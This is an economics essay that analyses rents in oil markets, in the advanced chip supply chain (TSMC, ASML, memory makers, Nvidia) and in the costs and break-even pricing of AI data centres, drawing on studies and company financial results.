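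The oil price fell by more than half in a few months without a similar fall in extraction costs. This is strong evidence that much of the earlier price was monopoly rent, although the sudden increase in supply may also have pushed the price below its long-run level. Saudi revenue dropped only slightly, because the country sold so much more oil. OPEC's total revenue, adjusted for inflation, fell to just above its pre-1973 level.

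Few experts had expected this. In 1980–81 a Stanford University project compared ten leading models of the oil market. None projected a lower real price in 2000 than in 1980, under any set of assumptions. Only three projected a fall by 1985, and each projected less than half of the actual fall by that year, which was before the collapse. An investor who valued an oil field at the 1981 price would have expected many years of rent that the field never earned.

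Prices then stayed low for more than a decade. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to the oil fields that companies had developed during the boom. These fields lasted a long time and cost little to run, so their owners kept producing even at prices too low to have justified developing them.

### How much did the restriction waste?

Asker and colleagues estimated how much more the world spent on extraction because it left cheap oil in the ground. Their data, from the consultancy Rystad Energy, cover 13,248 fields that produced 92% of the world's oil between 1970 and 2014. They include each field's yearly output, reserves, and operating and capital costs.

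The model kept the world's total output in each year at its actual level, but let the cheapest available fields supply it first. In it, competing owners who took the price as given would have done the same. No field could produce before it was discovered, or produce more than 10% of its reserves in a year unless it had actually done so.

In this imaginary market, OPEC countries supply over 90% of the world's oil in the 1970s instead of about half. Almost all of it comes from three fields, two of them parts of Ghawar and the other in Kuwait. Production from expensive fields comes later, which lowers the present value of its cost. Asker and colleagues estimate that extracting oil until the fields are exhausted costs $2,499 billion on the actual path and $1,756 billion on the cheapest one, in 2014 dollars discounted to 1970 at 5% a year. The difference of about $744 billion is the cost of producing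 oil from the wrong fields at the wrong time.

They attribute between 14.1% and 21.9% of that to market power. The lower figure, $105 billion, is the cost added by OPEC's restraint alone. To calculate it, they held OPEC's total output at its actual level, let the cheapest fields supply the oil inside and outside OPEC, and compared the cost with that of the fully competitive path. The higher figure, $163 billion, also includes the waste from the way OPEC members divided their output. Venezuela, for example, kept producing while cheaper Saudi oil stayed underground.

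Most of the remaining waste arose within countries, where taxes, wars and regional politics kept some costly fields producing ahead of cheaper ones. Errors in the cost data could also look like waste, so the economists ran 50 trials in which they multiplied each field's cost by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5. In 80% of the trials the estimate lay between $692 billion and $950 billion. The broad result therefore depends less on precise costs than on whether importing countries would really have relied on three fields for nearly all their oil.

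OPEC's rent could be much larger than the waste it caused. The $163 billion excludes both the extra money buyers paid to OPEC and the oil they went without. OPEC's members produced about 7.3 billion barrels a year in the 1980s, so each $10 they added to the price of a barrel brought them about $73 billion a year.

### Does running out of oil create a rent?

An exhaustible resource can also earn a rent with no cartel and no difference in costs, because a barrel sold today is not available to sell later. Harold Hotelling analysed this case in *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931). In its simplest form, his rule is that the price minus the cost of extraction rises at the rate of interest:

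pₜ − c = (p₀ − c)(1 + r)ᵗ

where p₀ is the price now, pₜ the price after t years, c the cost of extracting a barrel and r the yearly interest rate.

Suppose competing owners have 100 million barrels to sell either this year or next. Extraction costs $10 a barrel and the interest rate is 10%. In either year, buyers would take 51 million barrels at $30 and 49 million at $32. If the price is $30 this year and $32 next year, the owners sell exactly what they have. Selling a barrel now earns a rent of $20 after costs, which grows to $22 in the bank, the same as the owner would earn by waiting. If owners expected $36 next year, they would hold oil back, which would raise this year's price and lower next year's until they no longer gained by waiting. With unlimited oil, competition would push the price down to $10 in both years, leaving no rent.

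Oil prices have not followed this pattern. According to Adelman, the real price fell by about two-thirds between 1945 and 1970, rose many times over in the 1970s and then fell by two-thirds between 1980 and 1986. Extraction costs changed too, so he and Campbell Watkins looked at what buyers paid for American oil reserves still in the ground. Under Hotelling's rule, the value of those reserves should have risen at the rate of interest. But they found that an investor who held them between 1982 and 2002 would have lost money, even before allowing for risk.

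The period began when oil was unusually expensive, which made a poor return more likely. But companies also kept finding oil and learning to extract more of it. Countries outside OPEC had about 200 billion barrels of proved reserves at the end of 1970, produced 460 billion over the next 33 years and still had 209 billion left. OPEC's restrictions and the low cost of Gulf oil explain far more of the rent than the prospect of oil running out.

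A GPU-hour cannot earn a Hotelling rent because, unlike oil in the ground, it cannot be kept and sold later at a higher price. An owner who leaves a chip idle today cannot sell 48 hours of its time tomorrow. Selling today's hour gives up no future sale, so a competitive owner has no reason to hold it back once the price covers electricity and other running costs. Storing the chip would not help much, since newer chips make it less valuable. Data centre owners can still earn a quasi-rent when compute is short.

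### Who gained from the 2026 war?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Before the war, about 20% of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, according to MarineLink's *As Global Stockpiles Dry Up, US EIA Rises Oil Price Forecast* (2026). Most of that traffic stopped, and the resulting shortage raised the rent on every barrel that could still reach buyers.

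In November 2025 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2025) expected Brent crude, the main international benchmark, to average $55 in 2026. But Brent averaged $117 in April and peaked at $138 that month (Hydrocarbon Engineering, 2026). It averaged $85 in June, when the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the conflict. Then attacks on tankers resumed, and in September attackers hit a pipeline that carried Saudi oil to the Red Sea. Brent averaged $124 in October (Anadolu Ajansı, *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti*, 2026). By 1 December it had fallen to $94.79 (EconoTimes, *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices*, 2026).

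The countries with some of the cheapest oil were often unable to sell it. Between March and July, Iraq's output averaged about 60% below its February level and Kuwait's 57% below, according to the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). Brent averaged $69 a barrel in 2025, so Iraq would have needed a price of about $173 to make up for losing 60% of its sales. That is well above the April peak.

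Saudi Arabia did better because its pipeline to the Red Sea bypasses the strait. At the Brent price, its output in August was worth about 9% less than its February output would have been at the 2025 average price. In September it was worth 38% more, because the price was higher and less production was shut in. These estimates ignore shipping costs and damage to facilities. The United Arab Emirates, which left OPEC on 1 May, lost about a fifth of its output between March and July but none in August or September, when it earned the higher price on full production.

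Exporters outside the Gulf, such as Norway, could earn the higher price without losing any output to the closure. The big Western oil companies could do the same on most of their fields. BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil, Shell and TotalEnergies made a combined net profit of $56 billion in the third quarter (Bousso, 2026, *Big Oil Pockets Near-Record Profits but Spending Restraint Signals Long-Term Doubts*). BP's $8.5 billion was its highest quarterly profit ever. A lot of this profit came from refining and trading, so it isn't all rent from oil fields. Governments also take a share of the windfall through petroleum taxes.

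The companies seem to regard the extra profits as temporary. They cut their combined net debt from $204 billion in the first quarter to $117 billion in the third and spent $12.3 billion on share buybacks in the third quarter, but largely kept to their earlier investment plans. Shell lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $1 billion. This caution makes sense if the strait may reopen before a new field could start producing. The International Energy Agency expects supply to exceed demand in the last quarter of 2026 and by more in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Crude Rises in Later Snapshot as IEA Sees Fourth-Quarter Surplus* (2026).

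### Why shale drillers earned so little

Shale oil lies in dense rock that drillers must crack with high-pressure fluid before the oil will flow. In the 2010s, hundreds of American companies could lease land, hire a rig and a crew, and have a well producing within months. In Asker and colleagues' data, shale output rose from 24 million barrels in 2005 to about 2 billion in 2014, nearly half of all US production. Shale oil cost $32.60 a barrel to produce in 2014, compared with $7.40 at conventional onshore fields, but for several years oil sold for around $100.

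Investors in shale did badly. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, estimated in *The Great Compression* (2020) that over the previous decade the shale industry had spent $300 billion more than it brought in. Companies had written off more than $450 billion of invested capital, and more than 190 had gone bankrupt. The write-offs and bankruptcies are better evidence of poor returns than the overspending, because a fast-growing industry can spend more than it brings in and still be a good investment.

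A shale well typically loses well over half its initial output within a year, so drillers had to keep drilling just to maintain production. They also had little that competitors could not get, because service companies sold the same equipment and methods to everyone. Drillers bid against one another for the best land, so landowners received much of the rent in advance through lease payments and then took a share of the revenue. A driller with unusually good rock could earn a differential rent only if it had paid the landowner less than that rock's full value.

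The extra oil from shale also helped bring down the price, from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in early 2016. Oil buyers gained a great deal from shale, though many of the people who financed it did not.

After the pandemic crash of 2020, investors pressed the surviving companies to drill less and pay out more cash. Pioneer Natural Resources, one of the largest, lost $200 million in 2020 and earned $7.8 billion in 2022. Restraint explains only part of that improvement, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised the average oil price to about $100 a barrel in 2022. But the restraint has lasted. In October 2026 the EIA expected US crude output, including conventional oil, to rise from 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025 to only 13.9 million in 2026, despite a 39% rise in the average Brent price. Uncertainty about how long the war would last probably also discouraged drilling.

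### Are data centre builders like shale drillers?

Harris Kupperman, a hedge fund manager who blogs as Kuppy, likens data centres to shale oil in *Datacenters Are the New Shale Oil…* (2026). He recalls phoning shale executives in the late 2010s to beg them to stop drilling wells that would lose money with oil at about $55. They kept drilling because they had promised growth, had to satisfy lenders and did not want to look weak beside their peers. He sees the same behaviour among hyperscalers, which first spent most of their cash flow on data centres, then borrowed, and have now begun to raise money by selling shares. He thinks they will not stop until investors force them to.

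In both industries, many companies can build the asset, it loses value quickly, and each builder's new capacity lowers the price the others receive. Executives in both can also have personal reasons to keep building after the expected return falls below what investors require.

Kupperman's evidence on returns is much weaker. The conversation he prints is a composite of a few dozen calls, and the post contains no calculation for a data centre. In an earlier post, *Global Crossing Is Reborn…* (2025), he estimated that data centres built in 2025 would depreciate by $40 billion a year while earning $15–20 billion of revenue. That was a guess about revenue early in the boom, and the conclusion could reverse if revenue grew quickly. He also exaggerates when he writes that shale companies all went broke or sold for "pennies on the dollar". ExxonMobil agreed in 2023 to pay about $60 billion for Pioneer,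 a shale producer.

Hyperscalers are also harder to cut off from funding than the shale companies were. A typical shale driller had no other business and relied on lenders and shareholders to pay for new wells. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have large profits from other products, and Kupperman accepts that they can keep spending for some time. Any overbuilding could therefore last longer, since these companies can survive losses that would have ruined a driller. Neoclouds depend more on borrowing, so they are more like the shale drillers.

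Oil and compute also differ as products. Oil from a new well sells at almost the same price as oil from an old one, whoever owns it. Hyperscalers can use their own compute in advertising, search and software, or sell it together with other cloud services, so the rental price of a GPU does not include everything they earn from it. A reader of a reprint of Kuppy's *Datacenters are the new shale oil* objected that more compute makes AI models more intelligent, whereas more drilling does not make oil better. That could keep demand for compute growing for longer than demand for oil did, but if competing data centre owners can all add capacity, they may pass most of the gain on to AI developers and their customers.

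Data centre builders cannot all add capacity as quickly as shale drillers, who could hire more rigs and crews within months when the oil price rose. The builders need advanced chips from a handful of suppliers. A shortage of those chips can raise the earnings of data centres already running and let the suppliers charge more for new chips.

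## Why do a few chip makers earn large rents?

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, made a net profit of $55 billion on revenue of $122 billion in 2025. Very few companies can compete with it, because each new generation of chips requires enormous spending before the first sale, and engineers learn much of the skill only by producing chips in volume. Nvidia, which designs GPUs and owns no chip factories, earns even more by combining its designs with software and reserving a large share of TSMC's output. But high entry costs do not guarantee a rent. Intel lost its lead in manufacturing, and memory makers lost billions of dollars in 2023 before a shortage made them extremely profitable.

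### How advanced chip making narrowed to three companies

A chip factory, or fab, prints billions of tiny switches called transistors onto silicon discs called wafers, which manufacturers then cut into chips. The industry names each generation of the manufacturing process after a length, such as 3 nanometres, although the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Newer generations produce faster chips that use less power. More than 20 companies made leading-edge processors in the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still try to.

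Fabs have become far more expensive. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of a fab at about $2 billion, which fits plants for older technologies. Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new one at around $20 billion. But chip sales have also grown enormously, and a bigger market can usually support more companies.

The economist John Sutton explained why some growing markets stay concentrated in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a company cannot get back by leaving the business. Suppose first that technology fixes the sunk cost of entry at F. In a simple version of Sutton's model, N identical companies share a market with total sales of S, and each earns S/N² before paying for its entry. Companies keep entering until that profit only just covers the cost:

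S/N² = F, so N = √(S/F)

If entry costs $1 billion, a market of $9 billion has room for three companies and a market of $100 billion has room for ten.

In other industries, companies can win customers by spending more on a better product, and a larger market makes it worth spending more. If the spending needed to keep up rises from $1 billion to $11 billion as the market grows from $9 billion to $100 billion, there is still room for only three companies. Sutton called this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost, because competition determines how large it is. Advanced chips fit the description well. Phone makers and AI companies will pay much more for the best process than for the second best, so the leading manufacturers have kept raising their spending on research and fabs.

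This theory explains why there are few companies but not why they earn rents, because in the formula each company's profit only repays its entry cost. Siebert and Zulehner used the same logic in a study of memory chips. They had no data on what companies spent developing each generation, so they inferred it from a company's need to recover that money to survive.

A rent can still arise when nobody prevents entry, because the number of companies must be a whole number. Suppose the market is worth $100 billion and entry costs $7 billion. Three companies would each earn $11.1 billion before that cost, leaving each with a surplus of $4.1 billion. If a fourth entered, each would earn only $6.25 billion before that cost and lose money. The fourth company therefore stays out, and the other three keep their surplus.

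### Learning from production

A newcomer also has higher costs than an established producer, even with identical machines. The main reason is yield, the share of chips that work. Early in the production of a memory chip, as many as 90% may be faulty, but experience can bring that below 10%. A manufacturer has to make ten chips to sell one at a yield of 10%, but only 1.1 at a yield of 90%, so the cost of each working chip falls by almost nine-tenths.

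Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this learning in DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. They used quarterly shipments by individual companies between 1974 and 1992. On average, costs fell by about 20% each time a company's experience doubled, with estimates for different products ranging from 10% to 27%. A company learned roughly three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, whichever country the rival was in. Experience was therefore approximately

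E = own past output + 0.3 × everyone else's past output

Suppose one company has made 100 million chips and its only rival has made 20 million. If each learns 30% as much from a chip its rival makes as from one of its own, their experience is equivalent to making 106 million and 50 million chips. At a learning rate of 20%, the smaller company's costs are then about 27% higher than the leader's. They would be 68% higher if the companies could learn nothing from each other, so learning from rivals greatly reduces the leader's advantage but does not remove it.

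These estimates are inexact. Irwin and Klenow did not observe costs, so they inferred them from prices using a model of competition. When they allowed for steady technical progress unrelated to experience, the average learning rate was still 18%, but the estimate for one generation dropped to 1.3% and another rose to 31.5%. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same industry, found smaller learning effects after allowing for each company making several products.

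Memory chip makers' experience with one generation of chips usually helped them little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful benefit in only two of seven cases. When the 64K chip replaced the 16K chip, seven companies entered the market and five left.

A foundry's experience seems to last longer. Goldberg and colleagues found that foundries had a learning rate of about 22% between 2004 and 2019, and that some of the benefit carried over to other technologies made by the same foundry. That favours a company as varied as TSMC, which made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. Goldberg and colleagues also found that foundries learn from producers abroad, probably through shared customers and suppliers, joint research and the hiring of foreign engineers. But companies can refuse to share what they know. The economists found no country other than the United States that had built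 a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

### Customer trust and machines from a single supplier

A chip designer has to show the foundry its plans long before it sells anything, and has to fit its design to that foundry's process. Samsung and Intel sell their own chips, so their foundry customers may be showing plans to a competitor. TSMC has promised since it opened in 1987 never to compete with its customers, and its annual report for 2025 lists their trust as one of its main strengths. Moving to another foundry is also slow. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high output takes five to seven years.

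All three leading-edge manufacturers depend on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a chip. ASML spent about two decades developing these machines, partly with money from Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which bought a combined 23% of its shares in 2012. Its gross profit is now a little over half of its revenue.

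ASML's monopoly gives TSMC no advantage over Samsung or Intel, because they can buy the same machines. It does help keep Chinese foundries out, since export controls stop ASML from selling them EUV equipment. What ASML can charge is also limited, because a manufacturer that can keep using older machines will pay no more for a new one than the improvement is worth. TSMC does not plan to use ASML's newest type of machine, known as high-NA, until 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough for mass production, according to a transcript of TSMC's October 2026 call.

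### How much of TSMC's profit is rent?

TSMC's margins have risen as demand for AI chips has grown. The table compares the company's latest quarter with the third quarters reported in TSMC (2019), TSMC (2023) and TSMC (2025). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, including depreciation.

| Third quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Gross margin | Net profit as a share of revenue |
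|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.4 | 47.6% | 34% |
| 2023 | 17.3 | 54.3% | 39% |
| 2025 | 33.1 | 59.5% | 46% |
| 2026 | 46.7 | 66.4% | 51% |

TSMC's gross margin fell slightly in the third quarter of 2026, from 67.7% in the second, because the company was selling more chips made with its new 2-nanometre process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Its annualised return on shareholders' equity that quarter was 45.5%.

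Processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue that quarter. The company put its share of the foundry industry at 40% in 2025, up from 34% a year earlier. It counts packaging, testing and companies that make their own chips as part of the industry, but excludes memory. Analysts usually put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at around 90%.

TSMC's operating profit in 2025 was about NT$1.9 trillion, or NT$1.6 trillion after tax. *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* imply that shareholders and lenders had an average of about NT$5.9 trillion invested in the company, so its return on invested capital was about 27%. Nearly half of that capital was cash and securities, and without them the return was roughly 50%. If investors require 12% a year after tax on the full NT$5.9 trillion, NT$0.7 trillion of the profit was an ordinary return and the remaining NT$0.9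 trillion, or about $29 billion, was rent.

Returns on past research account for little of TSMC's rent. All of the company's operating expenses, including research, came to about NT$350 billion in 2025. Even if investors had another NT$1 trillion tied up in earlier research, a 12% return on it would reduce the rent by only NT$120 billion. The accounts probably also understate the value of older fabs, which can stay useful after TSMC has written off their equipment. But if its capital were 50% larger, the company would still have earned 18% on it.

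Some of TSMC's surplus only compensates its investors for the risk that it might have failed, as other chip makers did. Intel's manufacturing division made an operating loss of $13 billion in 2024, nearly half as much as TSMC's estimated rent in 2025.

That argument is weaker for the increase in margins since 2019, because TSMC was already ahead by then. TSMC's gross margin has risen by 19 percentage points since that year, which is worth about $9 billion on the latest quarter's revenue. Lower costs and fuller factories contributed, but much of the increase looks like a quasi-rent from the AI boom. The older part of the surplus has proved durable. During the slump of 2023, TSMC's third-quarter profit fell by 25% from a year earlier, but the company still made 39 cents of profit on each dollar of sales.

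TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, and spent $40.6 billion of that in the first nine months. It is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once instead of the usual four or five, according to 张, in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. When iron ore was scarce, newcomers such as Fortescue and Roy Hill added much of the new supply, but TSMC is adding most of the new leading-edge capacity itself, so it can slow the expansion if demand weakens. Wei said in October that the company had no intention of leaving business for others.

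Most of the rent goes to shareholders, whereas in oil governments took nearly all of it. Taiwan's government receives some as a shareholder, because its National Development Fund owns 6.4% of TSMC. TSMC paid a dividend of NT$18 a share in 2025, which gave the fund about NT$30 billion, or just under $1 billion. The government also collects company tax.

### How Intel lost its lead

For decades Intel was the world's most advanced chip manufacturer. It designed the processors in most personal computers and made them in its own fabs. Between 2018 and 2024 its gross margin fell from 62% to 33%, and it went from a net profit of $21 billion to a net loss of $19 billion, much of it due to large write-downs.

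Intel had planned to introduce its 10-nanometre process around 2016, but technical problems delayed high-volume production until 2019. Meanwhile, its rival AMD moved its most advanced chips to TSMC and could sell better processors. TSMC also had orders from Apple and many other phone companies, which gave it more production to learn from. Intel's fabs mostly made Intel's own chips, so each processor customer Intel lost also reduced the fabs' output.

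Intel had more manufacturing experience than anyone when it fell behind. That is consistent with Irwin and Klenow's finding that experience with one generation of chips may be of little use in the next. A chip maker has to renew its lead with each generation, about every three years, while a Pilbara miner keeps the deposit it has found. TSMC's rent could therefore disappear much faster than that of a miner with a good deposit.

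Intel is now winning interest in a different part of the business, the complex packaging that connects an advanced AI chip's processor to its memory. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that Intel's version was gaining ground, and Wei welcomed it. TSMC's shortage of packaging capacity was holding back its customers, so packaging from Intel would let TSMC sell more wafers, which bring in most of its revenue.

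### Why memory makers swing between losses and huge profits

Memory makers face high sunk costs and learn from production, but their rents have been much less stable than TSMC's. One company's standard DRAM chip can usually replace another's, so a small surplus can push down the price for every producer. Fabs take years to build and are expensive to leave idle. Companies often order new ones when prices are high and then keep producing when prices fall.

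In the mid-1980s a glut drove Intel out of DRAM, the product on which it had built its early business. Under a 1986 agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its companies to produce less. Irwin and Klenow estimate that, for two of the main types of chip, this affected the market about as much as a 25% rise in Japanese producers' costs would have. Producers outside the agreement gained too, as producers outside OPEC did from its cuts.

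Later gluts bankrupted Germany's Qimonda in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have made nearly all of the world's DRAM since then. All three still lost money on chips when demand fell after the pandemic, though many investors had expected steadier profits with only three large producers left. In 2023 SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion), and Samsung's chip division lost nearly 15 trillion won. Micron made a net loss of $5.8 billion on revenue of $15.5 billion in its 2023 financial year.

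AI then created enormous demand for high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor. Manufacturers had cut investment during the slump, and making more memory for AI left them less capacity to make it for phones and computers. SK Hynix earned an operating profit of about 47 trillion won in 2025, and by July 2026 a memory maker had reached a gross margin of 86%.

An 86% margin is far too high to be an ordinary return for long, but some of it compensates investors for earlier losses. An investor who financed a memory maker in 2022 had to bear the losses of 2023 before earning anything from the shortage. Most of the rest is a quasi-rent, which should shrink as new fabs open unless the three companies add capacity more slowly than they did after earlier booms.

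### What Nvidia's profit pays for

In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia's gross margin was 75% and its operating profit was $81 billion, more than the roughly $60 billion the company had spent on research in its entire history, not counting interest. Some of that profit rewarded investors for the risk that Nvidia's early work on AI would come to nothing, and other chip designers did fail, but most of it was rent.

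Part of the rent comes from good designs, including the networking that lets thousands of GPUs work together, and part comes from software. Nvidia introduced CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, in 2006, and developers have since written a vast amount of code that works best on its chips. Suppose a rival sells an equally good chip for $20,000, but a customer would have to spend $10 million rewriting its software to use it. If the customer needs 1,000 chips, the rewriting adds $10,000 a chip, so Nvidia can charge almost $30,000. If it needs a million, the rewriting adds only $10 a chip. The largest buyers therefore have the most to gain from leaving, and Google and Amazon both design their own AI chips.

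Companies that design rival chips still need somebody to manufacture them, and Nvidia has reserved much of the available capacity. In October 2025 it had committed to buy about $50 billion of components and manufacturing capacity. A rival with an excellent design may be unable to get enough wafers, memory or packaging to sell many chips. Nvidia has to pay for what it has reserved even if demand falls, so some of its profit is a reward for taking that risk. It wrote off about $2 billion of stock and commitments in the year to January 2023, when demand for its gaming chips dropped.

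In *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean compared Nvidia's revenue with the cost of the fabs that make its chips. Patel is a podcaster and Dean is a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI. They put TSMC's investment over five years at $150 billion, or $30 billion a year if the assets wear out in five years. They attributed 20% of TSMC's capacity to Nvidia, so about $6 billion of depreciation supported roughly $200 billion of Nvidia revenue in 2025. Nvidia's sales have about doubled since then.

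Nvidia's rent is smaller than the gap between those two figures, because the $6 billion leaves out TSMC's wages, materials, research and profit. In a footnote, Patel and Dean estimate that TSMC's revenue from AI chips was about $30 billion in 2025, five times the $6 billion. Nvidia also pays for memory, other components and its own engineers. By Patel and Dean's figures, it earned about $100 billion, or half of its revenue. The 20% share is uncertain, since $30 billion was about 27% of TSMC's revenue that year. Using 27% would raise the $6 billion to $8 billion.

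The calculation does show that fabs cost little compared with what buyers will pay for AI hardware. Patel and Dean conclude that Nvidia could afford to subsidise entire new generations of fabs. By that $6 billion measure, doubling TSMC's income from the capacity Nvidia used would have cost Nvidia 3% of its revenue. But more money cannot quickly replace five to seven years of development or experience in production. TSMC now invests about twice as much each year as it did in the period Patel and Dean studied, yet Wei said in July that the gap between demand and supply was still very big.

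### Why sell scarce chips for less than buyers would pay?

When a mine cannot meet demand, the ore price usually rises until some buyers drop out. TSMC and Nvidia have instead left many orders unfilled. In *Three theses on AI value capture* (May 2026), the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe this shortage as the main bottleneck in AI. They cite an estimate by the research company SemiAnalysis that AI chips took 9% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025 and would take 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Nvidia and the hyperscalers have multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers, which new entrants cannot easily match. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect chip suppliers to remain powerful, while competition limits AI developers' profits.

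They think TSMC and Nvidia hold prices down to increase the use of AI now and collect more revenue later. Wei's explanation is similar but emphasizes trust more. He told analysts that TSMC does not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive that. A foundry that exploited a shortage would also give its customers a strong reason to help Samsung or Intel catch up. At its July costs, TSMC would have to charge 2.3 times as much to match the memory makers' 86% margin. Memory buyers can switch suppliers more easily, so memory makers risk less future loyalty by charging as much as buyers will pay.

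A chip maker can show restraint in pricing and still raise its prices. TSMC's gross margin rose by seven percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, although the company attributes its recent gains mainly to lower costs and fuller factories. Some of the delay in raising prices may also be due to long contracts rather than a plan to enlarge the market.

Suppose Nvidia can supply one million chips, which cost it $12,000 each. Buyers want 1.5 million at a price of $40,000, and demand would fall to one million only at $60,000. If Nvidia charges $40,000, it makes $28 billion. The buyers who receive chips gain another $20 billion, because each chip is worth at least $20,000 more than they paid. Chinese steel mills gained in the same way when their annual ore contracts were priced below the spot market. A data centre owner can keep this gain if it rents out the chips at market rates,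 but passes it on if it has already promised customers cheap compute.

If TSMC raised its price by $3,000 a chip, Nvidia would make $3 billion less, but the supply of chips and what buyers are willing to pay for them would not change. The increase would move rent from Nvidia to TSMC without making AI more expensive, unless Nvidia responded by raising its own price. Nvidia is therefore the first to gain when TSMC charges less than it could.

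TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia earn the difference between their costs and the contract price of advanced compute. Whoever has the contracts, including the hyperscalers, earns the difference between the contract price and the market value. Garicano and Saa-Requejo therefore go too far when they write both that the market value is far above the contract price and that the rents are going to the suppliers. Their essay gives no profit figures for the suppliers, but TSMC's results and the 86% margin in memory support the broader claim that the suppliers earn large rents.

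Rationing also has drawbacks. Nvidia may sell a chip to a company that values it at $45,000 while another that would pay $80,000 goes without, unless the first company resells it or rents it out. Buyers who expect to receive only part of their order also have a reason to order more than they need. Wei said he believed each customer was telling the truth about its needs, but that those truths added together were "not a truth". TSMC now sends staff to check the construction and power supply of American data centres, so that its chips do not end up in storage.

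## What does an AI data centre cost, and what must it charge to break even?

An AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, which needs about as much electricity as a typical nuclear power plant produces, costs between $35 billion and $50 billion. About two-thirds of that pays for chips, servers and networking, which lose most of their value within a few years. At 2026 costs, an owner that needs a 12% return must charge roughly $3.70 an hour for each GPU in its first year. That price depends much more on how long the chips last and how many hours the owner sells than on the cost of electricity. A model from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace values a data centre a tenth the size at about $10 billion after costs, largely because it uses a starting price of $10 an hour.

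### What the money buys

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks large AI data centres through satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power used by servers and networking, excluding cooling. Servers and networking cost $26 billion of that, or 68%. The other $12 billion pays for land, buildings, cooling and electrical works. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was $44 billion, with almost the same split.

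*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that the research firm Bernstein estimated a total of about $35 billion and broke down the power equipment in more detail. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, and the batteries and electronics that bridge a power cut 4%. Cooling accounts for another 4%.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the report that presents the Carnegie model, cites Bank of America research that gives IT equipment a larger share, about 80%. That is hard to reconcile with what buildings cost. If the equipment costs $26 billion, an 80% share leaves only $6.5 billion for everything else. Yet *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs study, puts even a traditional cloud data centre at about $10 billion per gigawatt before chips, and a new AI one at $15–20 billion.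 Another Bank of America note estimates a total of $50 billion, with about two-thirds spent on chips and networking. Two-thirds is therefore the better-supported figure.

Data centres that use Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, cost more per gigawatt. The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimated $47 billion, including 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each (Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). Tom's Hardware reported a lower estimate from Morgan Stanley of $7.8 million per rack, up from about $4 million for the previous model. Nvidia plans to charge $55,000 for each of the 72 GPUs in a rack, so the GPUs make up about half of Morgan Stanley's figure. Memory makes up another quarter.

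Much of the capital cost is therefore rent earned by other companies. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, nearly $3 million of each $7.8 million rack is Nvidia's gross profit on the GPUs. The data centre's owner has to recover that money from customers before it earns any rent of its own.

### What it costs to run

Electricity is the largest running cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment that uses 71% of its maximum power on average, and another 14% for cooling and other overheads. On those assumptions, a one-gigawatt data centre spends about $590 million a year on electricity.

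Foxconn's chairman put the yearly electricity bill at $1.3 billion, which would fit a data centre that runs at full power all year and pays about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even so, he put yearly hardware depreciation at six times that amount.

Epoch AI estimates the full yearly cost at $8.5 billion, including a return on capital. Capital charges make up about $7.8 billion of this, leaving roughly $700 million for all running costs. Maintenance, staff, water and local taxes therefore add little beyond the cost of electricity. Bank of America says a typical data centre has 50–300 permanent jobs, and even 300 people at $200,000 each would cost only $60 million a year.

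### The break-even price

The user cost of capital, introduced earlier with a $100 machine, gives the price at which an owner earns only an ordinary return:

price per GPU-hour = [K × (r + d) + c] ÷ (8,760 × u)

K is the capital cost per GPU, r the required yearly return, d the share of its value the equipment loses each year, and c the yearly running cost. A year has 8,760 hours, and u is utilisation, here the share of those hours that customers pay for.

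OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, uses a little over 200 megawatts for about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, or roughly 2 kilowatts each. Nvidia sells these GPUs in pairs, but they are counted individually here. A gigawatt can therefore power about 500,000 GPUs. By Epoch AI's figures, each GPU requires $52,000 of servers and networking and $24,000 of building and power equipment, and costs about $1,400 a year to run.

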